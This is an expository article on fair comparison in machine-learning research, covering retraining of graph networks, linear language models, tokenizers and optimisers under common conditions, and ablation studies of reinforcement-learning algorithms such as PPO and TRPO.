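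How the drafters rank, and even whether drafting helps, also depends on how busy the server is. When it handles many requests at once, the GPU has less spare capacity, so checking tokens that the target then rejects slows generation more. One version of Eagle-3 had the target check up to 60 tokens per step. It was the fastest of five Eagle-3 configurations with a single request, at 2.49 times the ordinary speed, but the slowest with 64 requests, at 0.34 times. A version that checked only 8 tokens stayed above the ordinary speed throughout.

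Verma found a different pattern with a simpler method that copies likely continuations from earlier text. It ran at 0.45 times the ordinary speed with one request, 1.30 times with 4 and 1.01 times with 64. Verma attributes the slowdown with one request to short, unrepetitive prompts, which give the method little to copy. Because these figures come from a single series of runs, the result for 64 requests can't be distinguished from no speedup.

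## Retraining competing models under common conditions

The most direct way to test a published gap is to train the old and new models again under the same conditions. Researchers give every model the same data, with the same division into training, validation and test sets. They allow each model the same tuning budget, choose between settings by the same rule (usually the best validation score) and repeat the final training with several seeds. They can then calculate how much of the gap is left:

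share that survives = gap after retraining / published gap

In the comparison of drafters for speculative decoding, a third of the published gap on GSM8K remained after retraining. A negative share of the gap means the models' order has reversed.

When retraining narrows the gap between an old model and a new one, it also matters which model's score changed. If the old model improves and the new one stays where it was, the published baseline was weak. If the new model gets worse, the researchers who retrained it may have trained it badly, so the smaller gap is poor evidence about the idea behind the model.

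Between 2018 and 2021, researchers in several fields retrained competing models under common conditions. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) tuned old and new language models with an automated search. They found that the LSTM, a design from the 1990s, outperformed more recent models once it was suitably regularised. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined methods that train a network to place similar images close together, and concluded that years of reported progress had brought marginal improvements at best. In *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, Errica, Podda and colleagues (2020) found that on some datasets, graph networks did no better than simple baselines that ignored the connections in the graph.

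Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) argued in *Revisiting ResNets* that training and scaling methods may matter more than architectural changes for image classifiers. When Wightman and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 and ResNet-50-D, most of the published gap between them disappeared, which is consistent with this argument.

### Classifying the nodes of a graph

Graph networks are among the models that researchers have retrained most extensively. In node classification, a model predicts a category for each item in a graph, such as the topic of each paper in a citation network. Classic graph networks pass information between neighbouring nodes, one step per layer. Graph transformers add attention, which lets a node draw on any other node, and many papers reported that this made them considerably more accurate than classic networks.

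Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, retrained three classic networks (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT) and seven graph transformers on 18 datasets, which ranged in size from 890 nodes to 2.4 million. The search space for the classic networks followed that of Polynormer, one of the transformers.

| Setting | Values in the search space |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 |
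| Width of the hidden layers | 64, 256, 512 |
| Dropout rate | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Number of layers | 1 to 10 |
| Normalisation | None, batch or layer |
| Residual (shortcut) connections | With or without |

The search space contained 2,160 combinations of settings. The transformers had the same search space, plus the ranges their own papers gave for any additional settings. Every reported score is an average over five runs.

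A classic network came first on 17 of the 18 datasets. The table shows how Polynormer's lead over GCN, the simplest of the three classic networks, changed on six of those datasets.

| Dataset | Published lead, in points | Lead after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 18.86 | 1.39 |
| pokec | 10.65 | −0.27 |
| ogbn-products | 8.18 | 1.49 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 6.11 | 1.16 |
| Computer | 4.03 | −0.21 |
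| Cora | 1.65 | −1.67 |

Almost all of this change came from GCN. On Roman-Empire, a graph of words from a Wikipedia article, GCN's accuracy rose from 73.69% to 91.27%, while Polynormer's rose from 92.55% to 92.66%. The published GCN baseline was therefore very weak, and the retrained Polynormer performed as well as the original.

Retraining also improved some transformers. On pokec, a social network, SGFormer improved from 73.76% to 82.44%, which reduced Polynormer's lead over it from 12.3 points to 3.6. Uneven tuning had therefore also exaggerated the differences between transformers.

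The count of 17 wins overstates the classic networks' lead. In 11 of the 17 cases, the best classic network led the best transformer by less than half a point. On ogbn-products, GraphSAGE led Polynormer by 0.07 points, while GraphSAGE's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.36 across runs. The classic networks also had three chances to win each dataset, although the transformers usually had more. GCN alone had a higher average than every transformer on 13 datasets, which is still strong evidence that the classic networks had caught up, but much weaker evidence that they are better.

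Roman-Empire is the dataset where a transformer stayed ahead. Polynormer led GCN there by 1.39 points, which is about 7% of its published lead but more than twice either network's standard deviation.

### How much of the improvement was tuning

Luo and colleagues describe their changes as slight hyperparameter tuning, but the search space includes normalisation layers and residual connections, which are parts of the network. They removed these components one at a time to measure each one's effect.

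Residual connections mattered most on graphs whose connected nodes often belong to different classes. Without them, GCN's accuracy on Roman-Empire fell from 91.27% to 74.84%, close to the original published score. Most of the published gap on this dataset therefore came from missing residual connections, which are unrelated to attention. Tuning the learning rate alone would probably not have revealed this.

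Normalisation mattered more on large graphs. Removing it lowered GraphSAGE's score by 4.79 points on ogbn-proteins, which has 132,534 nodes, but usually made little difference on the smaller datasets. Dropout helped almost everywhere. Removing it lowered GraphSAGE's score by 2.70 points on PubMed, a citation network, and by 6.57 on Roman-Empire. The best number of layers was between 2 and 6 on most graphs where neighbouring nodes tended to be similar, while deeper networks did better where they tended to differ.

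These effects can't be added up to explain the total improvement, because the components interact. Removing a component may also exaggerate its importance, because the rest of the network was tuned with it in place. For example, a network without residual connections might do better with fewer layers.

The retrained GCN is thus an old idea with a modern implementation. It is a fair baseline for testing whether a graph transformer's attention across the whole graph helps, since many transformers also contain message-passing layers. But someone who downloads a plain GCN and tunes only its learning rate should not expect these scores.

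### Whole graphs and multiple labels

Luo, Shi and Wu (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, extended the comparison to 14 datasets, each containing many separate graphs, such as molecules. Most of the tasks require a prediction about a whole graph. They gave three classic networks (GCN, GIN and GatedGCN) up to six additions: edge features, normalisation, dropout, residual connections, positional encodings and feed-forward layers. Edge features describe the connections between nodes, such as the type of chemical bond. Positional encodings describe where a node lies in the graph.

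The improved classic networks came first on 8 datasets and third on the other 6. The margins again varied greatly. On ogbg-ppa, a collection of protein networks, GatedGCN scored 82.6%, compared with 80.2% for GraphGPS, the best transformer. On the molecular dataset ogbg-molhiv, GatedGCN effectively tied with a model called Subgraphormer, scoring 0.8040 to its 0.8038, with standard deviations above 0.016 for both.

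This study was only partly a comparison under common conditions. Luo and colleagues retrained the rival transformers using the same search space as the classic networks, but none of the retrained versions beat its published score, so they reported the published scores instead. They also didn't search every combination of settings.

Reporting the published scores favors the transformers, so it can't explain the eight first places. But it makes the other six results harder to interpret, because the newer models' scores come from their original pipelines. The new search may also have missed the transformers' best settings, since it didn't improve on any of their published scores. There was less reason to expect an improvement for GraphGPS, because the study adopted its search space.

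The newer models kept some substantial leads. On PascalVOC-SP, where the task is to label regions of photographs, GSSC scored 0.456 and the original GatedGCN 0.388. GSSC is a state-space model, which processes information through a running memory instead of attention. The additions raised GatedGCN to 0.426, cutting GSSC's lead to 0.030, or 44% of its original size. The remaining lead is several times the variation between runs, but it could still come partly from differences in training.

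Here too, the classic networks depended heavily on their additions. Without edge features, GatedGCN's accuracy on ogbg-ppa fell from 82.6% to 9.5%. Positional encodings and feed-forward layers are also standard in graph transformers, so the two kinds of model differed much less in this study than their names suggest. The results show that attention across the whole graph is often unnecessary, but they don't show that a transformer's other parts are unnecessary.

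*Rethinking Multi-Label Node Classification* (Xiao and Zhang, 2026) applied the same approach to nodes that can have several labels, such as proteins with several functions. It compared tuned classic networks with CorGCN, a recent method that builds a separate subgraph for each label. The table gives macro-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks nodes that have a label above nodes that don't. Random guessing scores 50.

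| Dataset | CorGCN | Best tuned classic network |
|---|---|---|
| Humloc | 77.31 | 79.35 |
| PPI | 77.54 | 84.50 |
| BlogCatalog | 54.48 | 61.52 |
| Delve | 96.84 | 98.69 |
| PCG | 64.86 | 63.99 |

Xiao and Zhang conclude that CorGCN's special treatment of labels may still help on PCG, but their own tests of individual components cast doubt on this. A GCN without residual connections beat CorGCN on PCG, scoring 66.24, and did so on the two other measures in that test as well. The search was meant to determine whether to use residual connections, so a better search might have removed CorGCN's only win. But picking this version after seeing its test score would also be a form of selection, and the differences are small, so PCG is best treated as a tie.

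On BlogCatalog, a basic GCN with no normalisation, dropout or residual connections scored 62.21, well above CorGCN and slightly above the improved GCN, so these additions can't explain why GCN beat CorGCN on this dataset. The PPI results are inconsistent. The improved GCN scored 82.88 in one comparison and 85.44 in another, where a version without dropout reached 91.00. All three scores are higher than CorGCN's, so it is fairly safe to conclude that GCN outperforms CorGCN on PPI, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

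The classic networks also trained faster and used less memory. On Humloc, GCN took 109 milliseconds per epoch and used at most 105 MB of GPU memory, compared with 410 milliseconds and 227 MB for CorGCN. Main memory use differed much less proportionally, at 1,183 MB for GCN and 1,373 MB for CorGCN.

### Strict alignment of language models

Language models are much more expensive to retrain and take more work to make comparable. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch, nearly all on 1 trillion tokens. Sixteen were transformers, and the other 48 were linear models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

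The linear models came from three families, and two of them differ mainly in how they update this memory. Let S be the memory, k a key that identifies where to store something, and v the value to store. Gated linear attention (GLA) lets the old memory fade and adds the new value:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ

Gated DeltaNet first looks up what the memory already returns for the key, and then stores only the correction:

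Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Here α controls how quickly the memory fades and β how strongly the model writes to it. Comparing the usual implementations would not isolate this difference, because they also differ in memory size and in how they divide their parameters. In the table, d is the width of the network, and the MLP is the part of each block that processes each token separately.

| Model | Parameters per block (memory layer + MLP) | Memory entries per block |
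|---|---|---|
| GLA, default | 4d² + 8d² | 256d |
| Gated DeltaNet, default | 6d² + 6d² | 384d |
| Mamba2, default | Two memory layers, no MLP | 512d |
| All three after alignment | 6d² + 6d² | 256d |

At 8 billion parameters, the aligned MLP had 7d² parameters instead of 6d². Models of the same size also shared the seed, tokenizer, depth, width, number of training tokens and evaluation software. The linear models had the same context length, batch size and number of steps, and at a given learning rate they trained on identical batches in the same order. Allen-Zhu trained each model with two or three learning rates, chosen in a wider preliminary search.

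He also improved GLA and Gated DeltaNet by shrinking an oversized component and using the saved parameters elsewhere in the memory layer. He calls the new versions GLA5 and GDN2. He trained every model with and without Canon layers, which he had invented earlier. These layers mix each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. The table gives average scores on 13 standard benchmarks.

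| Parameters | GLA5 | GDN2 | GLA5 with Canon | GDN2 with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

GDN2 led at every size without Canon layers, but with them its lead nearly disappeared. Allen-Zhu infers that Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate memory helps mostly by mixing neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do more efficiently. If so, readers of a comparison without Canon layers would wrongly credit the memory design for a gain that comes mostly from this mixing.

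This explanation fits the averages better than it fits MMLU, a broad knowledge test and one of the 13 benchmarks. GDN2's lead on MMLU fell from 2.8 to 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and from 1.8 to 1.0 at 8 billion, so roughly half of it remained. But MMLU scores fluctuate by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, so these leads are uncertain.

Canon layers kept their advantage, raising the average score of transformers by 0.8 to 1.5 points in all four combinations of model size and training length. In each one, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them. Allen-Zhu has an interest in this result, but his 8-billion-parameter baseline, an ordinary transformer, scored 2.5 points higher than one that Nvidia had trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. The models with Canon layers also encoded token positions differently, so the gain comes from the two changes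 together.

The same layers had shown no clear benefit in an earlier controlled comparison of models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, where the differences were generally smaller than the variation between seeds. When a gap vanishes after retraining, the experiment may therefore have been too small to detect it. The later runs used both more tokens and better data, so it is unclear which made the difference visible.

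### What remained unequal

Transformers and linear models trained under less closely matched conditions. The linear models took two to three times as many steps with smaller batches. At the two smaller sizes, they also trained on longer passages and had three learning rates to choose from instead of two. Allen-Zhu argues that these differences favor the linear models. Such an advantage makes their benchmark leads over transformers less convincing and the evidence of their weaknesses stronger.

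One such weakness, in recalling facts from the prompt, didn't show in the benchmark averages. Equal training conditions can't correct for a benchmark that leaves out an important skill. With Canon layers, GLA5 and GDN2 had higher averages than the transformers at every size. But when a prompt stated five people's birth years among 500 tokens of unrelated text, the transformers recalled the requested year at least 99.5% of the time, while the linear models did so between 72% and 98% of the time.

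Strict alignment can also change the model being tested. Mamba2 normally has no MLP, so Allen-Zhu replaced half its memory layers with MLPs, and he limits his conclusions about Mamba2 to this variant. The replacement makes the comparison of memory designs cleaner, but the results are a less reliable guide to how the standard Mamba2 would perform.

Cost limits such studies as well. One 8-billion-parameter run took about 40,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100,000. The 64 final runs took about 1.2 million GPU-hours, and developing the aligned models took about another million. Allen-Zhu therefore spent his budget on testing different learning rates instead of repeating runs with different random seeds.

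### Equal tokens and equal text

An equal number of training tokens means an equal amount of text only if the models share a tokenizer. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 language models with different tokenizers but the same architecture, data sources and number of steps. They also gave the same initial weights to tokens that appeared in several vocabularies. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text varied greatly.

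| Tokenizer | Text in 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| ByT5 | about 100 GB |
| Comma | about 278 GB |
| Gemma-2 | about 471 GB |

ByT5 treats every byte as a token, while Gemma-2 can represent a whole common word with a single token. The Gemma-2 model was therefore trained on almost five times as much text as the ByT5 model. The vocabularies also range from 259 to more than 256,000 entries, so the models need different numbers of parameters to represent tokens.

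Altıntaş and colleagues considered giving every model the same text rather than the same number of tokens. They decided against this because the models would train for different numbers of steps, leaving some undertrained or overtrained compared with others. They also regard compression as part of what a good tokenizer provides. Both budgets are defensible, and the choice depends on whether tokenizers are to be compared at a fixed amount of training computation (equal tokens) or on a fixed collection of documents (equal text).

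To check their choice, they trained four models on the same text. The Comma model needed 161,938 steps, compared with 100,000 for Llama-3.2 and 95,584 for Gemma-2. The table shows the average share of accuracy each model lost when questions contained typing errors, unusual characters and similar changes.

| Tokenizer | Loss with equal tokens | Loss with equal text |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.22 | 0.24 |
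| Gemma-2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Comma was the most robust of the four tokenizers when the models trained on equal numbers of tokens, but not when they trained on equal amounts of text. This change in ranking probably means little, because the Llama-3.2 model's loss differed by 0.03 between the two comparisons even though it trained for the same number of steps on nearly the same text, in a slightly different order. Its loss also ranged from 0.24 to 0.27 across three initial seeds. The differences among the four tokenizers are too small to rank them from single runs.

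The check supports Altıntaş and colleagues' conclusion that the amount of text does not explain robustness, but only for tokenizers whose compression differs moderately. It leaves out ByT5, for which equal text would make the largest difference, and TokenMonster, which had the lowest loss of all 14 tokenizers at 0.17.

### A shared recipe or separate tuning

The main objection to retraining under common conditions is that those conditions may suit one model better than another. Researchers usually develop a training recipe by adjusting it until a particular architecture performs well. When Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, for example, the ranking depended on which network's recipe they used, so a study with only one recipe could have favored either network.

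The usual reply is to tune each model separately with an equal budget. Research on optimisers shows how much tuning can matter. Developers of new optimisers have claimed to save 29–50% of training compared with AdamW, the standard choice. Allen-Zhu reports that Wen and colleagues found savings of at most 9% for one group of these optimisers against a well-tuned baseline at 1.2 billion parameters.

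When models are tuned separately, an equal budget can mean the same number of trials or the same computing time. The same number of trials favors models with few settings to tune, because the trials cover a smaller search space more thoroughly. Luo and colleagues tuned extra settings for the transformers, so those models needed more trials for an equally thorough search. The same computing time favors fast models instead. On MalNet-Tiny, one of the datasets in the 2025 study, an epoch took 46 seconds for GraphGPS and 6 seconds for the improved GCN, so the GCN could train for more than seven times as many epochs in the same time. Even when both trials and computing time are equal, the size of the budget can change the ranking if one model's scores vary more, as the theory of the best of n trials implies.

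Even when models are retrained under common conditions, the choice of hyperparameter search space can favor one of them, as it did in the comparison of SGD and Adam. The 2024 study of node classification is less open to this criticism because it took its search space from Polynormer, the strongest competitor. The same results would be less convincing if the space had come from a paper on GCN.

Tuning each model separately is the better default for comparing ideas, since it doesn't assume that one recipe suits every model. Researchers can check the tuning by seeing whether each retrained model at least matches its published score under the same evaluation. Polynormer did so on Roman-Empire, which makes its small remaining lead more credible. A lower score may mean that the tuning was unfair and a better search would restore the gap, but the published score may also have been lucky.

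Tuning every training setting separately for each large language model usually takes too much compute. Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate for each model but kept most other settings the same among the transformers and among the linear models. His comparisons therefore partly measure how well each architecture suits those shared settings.

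## Experiments that vary one training choice at a time

Retraining can show that an old model performs as well as a new one, but the retrained model usually differs from the original in several ways. To find out which change mattered, researchers switch one training choice on or off and keep the rest fixed. When they remove parts from a complete system, they call the experiment an ablation.

The result holds only for the settings that stayed fixed. Suppose y₀₀ is the score with choices A and B both off, y₁₀ the score with only A on, y₀₁ with only B on, and y₁₁ with both on. The interaction, like the one between architecture and recipe for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, is A's effect with B minus its effect without B:

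interaction = (y₁₁ − y₀₁) − (y₁₀ − y₀₀)

Researchers who switch on one choice at a time never measure y₁₁, the result with both choices on, so they can't detect an interaction. A factorial experiment tests every combination. For k on/off choices, this takes 2ᵏ configurations, while testing each choice singly takes k + 1. Four choices therefore require 16 configurations instead of 5, and fifty require about 10¹⁵ instead of 51.

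### PPO, TRPO and their codebases

Many of these experiments come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from rewards. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Two popular algorithms, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and the later Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), change the policy in small steps, because data collected under one policy are unreliable for evaluating a very different one.

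Both algorithms make actions more likely if they turned out better than average. Let r be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average action. TRPO maximises the average of r · A, subject to a limit on how much the two policies may differ. PPO has no such limit and instead maximises the average of

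min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. If A is 1 and ε is 0.2, raising r from 1 to 1.2 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. Many researchers credited this clipping for PPO's better results.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters on simulated robots. The table gives the average total reward and its standard error over five runs, and includes PPO for comparison.

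| Implementation | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| TRPO, rllab library | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines library | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines library | 2,790 ± 62 | 2,201 ± 323 |

On HalfCheetah, the OpenAI Baselines version of PPO beats the Baselines version of TRPO by 1,996 points, but it beats the original TRPO code by only 262, which is less than one standard error of the difference. The three TRPO programs differ in several ways, including the optimiser for one of their networks, so this comparison shows that the code matters but not which part of it makes the difference.

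Henderson and colleagues also varied hyperparameters one at a time. PPO's score on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61 when they enlarged the policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300. Updates to the larger network changed the policy about 34 times as much, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The researchers suggest that a large network may need a different learning rate or clipping range. The experiment shows the effect of changing the network's size alone, so it does not establish that large networks are bad for PPO.

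### The code behind PPO's lead

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescales rewards, normalises the agent's observations, and initialises the weights in a particular way. None of the additions is specific to PPO, and the usual TRPO baseline lacked them.

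Engstrom and colleagues tested four of the nine additions, because testing all nine would have taken too much compute. The four were reward scaling, a scheme for setting the initial weights, a gradually falling learning rate, and a limit on changes to the network that predicts future rewards. The researchers trained PPO with all 16 combinations on two tasks and tuned the learning rate separately for each combination. The first three additions each had a large effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores.

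They then combined both algorithms with and without the additions, training at least 80 agents for each score.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with additions | PPO without additions | PPO with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

Researchers usually compare TRPO without the additions to PPO with them. On Hopper, PPO leads by 470 in that comparison, but by only 47 when both algorithms have the additions and by 99 when neither has them, so most of the 470 lead comes from the additions.

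Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the additions matter more than the choice of algorithm, and that the algorithm makes no significant difference once the additions are equal. The scores support the first conclusion, although on Walker2d the additions raised TRPO's score by only 259, about the same as the 242 gained by switching from TRPO to PPO with the additions in place. The second conclusion doesn't fit Humanoid, where PPO led by 88 without the additions and trailed by 224 with them. The interaction is −312, larger in magnitude than PPO's lead of 220 in the usual comparison. Tuning may explain part of this reversal, because they searched for the best set of additions for TRPO but gave PPO the standard set.

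PPO without clipping scored 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, fairly close to ordinary PPO, but its score of 2,867 on Walker2d was 425 lower. The version without clipping also had a tuned set of additions, so the test may understate how much clipping helps.

Clipping has no effect on the first step of an update, because the new and old policies are still identical and r is 1 for every action. The size of that step depends on the optimiser and its learning rate. When Engstrom and colleagues measured r during training on Humanoid, its highest values were consistently outside the clipping range, with or without the additions.

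### Testing more than fifty choices

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) put more than 50 choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They couldn't sample all the choices at random, because nearly every combination contained at least one setting that prevented learning. Varying one choice at a time could also mislead, because some choices, such as the learning rate and batch size, need to be tuned together.

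They therefore divided the choices into eight groups, such as network architecture and normalisation, and randomly sampled the choices in one group at a time. They varied the learning rate in every group and took the remaining settings from a configuration close to PPO's defaults. For each value of a choice, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the score to expect from tuning the rest of the group with 20 random trials.

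Starting with smaller weights in the policy network's last layer, a choice that papers rarely mention, had one of the largest effects, raising the score on Humanoid by 66%. It made the agent's first actions close to zero and nearly independent of what it observed. Changing the function that keeps actions within the allowed range raised the score on HalfCheetah by 30%. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that this helped mostly because it also made the first actions smaller. If so, using both changes would gain less than the sum of their separate effects.

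They also compared six training objectives, and PPO's objective did best on four of the five tasks. The fixed settings were close to PPO's defaults, which may have favored it. However, PPO also led on Ant and Humanoid, which were not in the original PPO paper, so its developers had not tuned those defaults for these tasks.

### Choices hidden in the environment

The environment also has settings that can change an agent's score. Papers usually define algorithms for a Markov decision process, a mathematical model with states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that researchers rarely say how a benchmark corresponds to this model. For example, the usual software for Atari video games repeats each action for four frames and shows the agent its last four observations together,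 so a "state" in the model is not a single screen of the game.

Castro varied four environment settings for DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action: the number of repeated frames, the number of observations shown together, the available actions, and whether losing a life ends the episode. All four could have a large effect. The popular libraries CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end the episode after a lost life by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. Two papers can therefore report DQN scores on the same game even though their agents trained under different rules.

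Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, traced some differences between libraries to a setting of this kind. They ran PPO from five libraries on 56 Atari games with the same hyperparameters. Half of the runs with three of the libraries scored above a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with the other two. Even the three better implementations differed significantly on nine games.

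To find the cause, Hundal and colleagues removed differences between these three programs and reran them. OpenAI Baselines allowed more than 108,000 frames per episode, while the other two stopped at 108,000. With the same limit, its average score on the game Atlantis fell from 2.09 million to 0.85 million, close to the other programs' 0.88 and 0.95 million. Some of the original gap may not reflect skill, because a longer episode gives an agent more time to score. Using the same limit removed the significant differences on three of the nine games.

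The programs also differed in how they handled gradients, which determine each weight update. Hundal and colleagues switched off two of these features, and the differences in score remained. They infer that further inconsistencies may explain the differences in the other six games. This is convincing for ChopperCommand, where OpenAI Baselines scored 914 and the others 5,519 and 6,057. The evidence is weaker for the other five games, with p-values between 0.006 and 0.036, because 56 tests at the 5% level would produce about three significant results by chance.

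They also repeated part of an earlier hyperparameter study with a different implementation of DDPG, another algorithm for controlling robots. They report that two of the study's three conclusions flipped. In both cases, the previously best setting was no longer clearly better than the alternatives, but it was not worse either. Five runs per setting on a single task provide only weak evidence that the settings are equally good.

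### One hundred runs per task

These experiments often use five runs per setting, which can give a poor picture of how an algorithm behaves. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) trained 100 agents on each of 59 robot tasks, using PPO and another algorithm, SAC. Only about 32% of the sets of scores were consistent with a normal distribution. About 30% of PPO's runs failed on a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright.

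At that failure rate, five runs would include no failures 17% of the time and three or more 16% of the time, so a researcher could easily conclude that a switch had prevented or caused failures when it had no effect.

Tanaka and Mahmood measured the spread of the runs as

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest score − lowest score)

where the denominator covers the full range of scores on a task. On 21 tasks that all the tested algorithms could at least partly learn, the spread averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC.

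They then added two kinds of normalisation to the agents' networks, first separately and then together. For PPO, normalisation generally narrowed the spread or raised the median score, and using both kinds helped most. For SAC, the spread generally stayed the same or widened. They kept each algorithm's default hyperparameters, so normalisation might still help SAC after retuning.

### DrQ and its missing baseline

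Removing a method's new component is sometimes the most informative experiment. DrQ adds data augmentation, which randomly alters the images the agent sees, to a 2016 algorithm called dueling. Dueling estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. The DrQ paper reported an 82% gain over a different algorithm, data-efficient Rainbow, on a benchmark that allows only 100,000 interactions with each Atari game, but it did not compare DrQ with dueling.

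Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, ran the missing comparison by training dueling with the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper. Dueling scored 11% below the original DrQ implementation and 15% above a later reimplementation. The 82% is relative to another baseline, so these results do not contradict it, but they show that it is a poor estimate of how much augmentation adds.

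On a scale where dueling scores 100, the original DrQ scores about 112 and its reimplementation about 87. The original scores about 29% higher than the reimplementation, a larger gap than either has with dueling. Researchers would need to run the same program with and without augmentation to tell whether it helped.

Dueling's rank depends on whether the scores are summarized by median or mean. Among seven older algorithms, it had the highest median across the games, at 0.230 on a scale where 1 is human performance. The next best, C51, had 0.094. But dueling's mean was 0.292, lower than C51's 0.311 and Double-Q's 0.317.

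C51 is one of the algorithms that researchers often chose as baselines because they did well with 200 million frames of training. Korkmaz argues that such results poorly predict which algorithm will do best with little data. The ranking of algorithms can therefore depend on how much training they receive.

### Optimisers for language models

The amount of training also affects comparisons of optimisers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Developers of new optimisers had claimed savings of 29–50%, which amount to speedups of 1.4 to 2 times.

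Wen and colleagues suspected that many of these claims relied on a poorly tuned baseline. Several papers had copied AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Tuning only that learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Using the same settings for all optimisers would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion.

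The researchers tuned each optimiser separately, one hyperparameter at a time. They started near the settings recommended in the optimiser's paper, tried every value on a list for one hyperparameter, and switched to the best if it lowered the loss, a measure of prediction error, by more than 0.003. They then moved to the next hyperparameter and repeated the whole process until nothing improved. In one search for AdamW, a longer warm-up of the learning rate reduced the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch reduced it to 3.263.

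Wen and colleagues ran the full search in six settings. In six more, they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values changed with model size or the amount of data. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best values from formulas fitted to the smaller models.

They defined speedup as

speedup = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the other optimiser needs

The best speedup over AdamW was 1.4x. The fastest optimisers, including Muon, Soap and Kron, multiply a layer's gradients by a matrix, whereas AdamW scales each weight's gradient separately. Matrix-based optimisers also beat AdamW in AlgoPerf, a competition between training methods.

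The speedup shrank as the models grew, from 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Better tuning of AdamW explains much of the gap between the claimed speedups and 1.4, but it is unclear why the speedup fell further with size. Errors in the predicted hyperparameters may have contributed, because Wen and colleagues checked the predictions at 1.2 billion parameters with a full search only for AdamW. If the predictions were worse for Muon than for AdamW, Muon's true speedup would be higher.

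A speedup of 1.1 may also have little practical value, because it is measured in tokens rather than time, and a step with a matrix-based optimiser can take up to 10% longer than one with AdamW even in a good implementation. On ten standard tests, the largest models averaged 67.15% with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon after the longest training.

### Rankings that change with the training budget

An optimiser that leads early in training can still finish behind. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimisers could cross several times as the learning rate fell, which usually happens towards the end of a run. They also found that some settings reduced the loss quickly at first and then stopped helping, so they recommend comparing only finished runs.

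The ranking of finished runs also depended on the amount of data. The common Chinchilla guideline recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Muon was the best optimiser with one to four times that amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. At sixteen times, Soap also beat Muon on models with 130 million and 300 million parameters.

Semenov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar benchmark and reached a different ranking, in which Mars and AdEMAMix, two variants of AdamW, beat Muon. According to Wen and colleagues, the main reason is probably batch size. Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, and Mars and AdEMAMix are designed to reduce noise.

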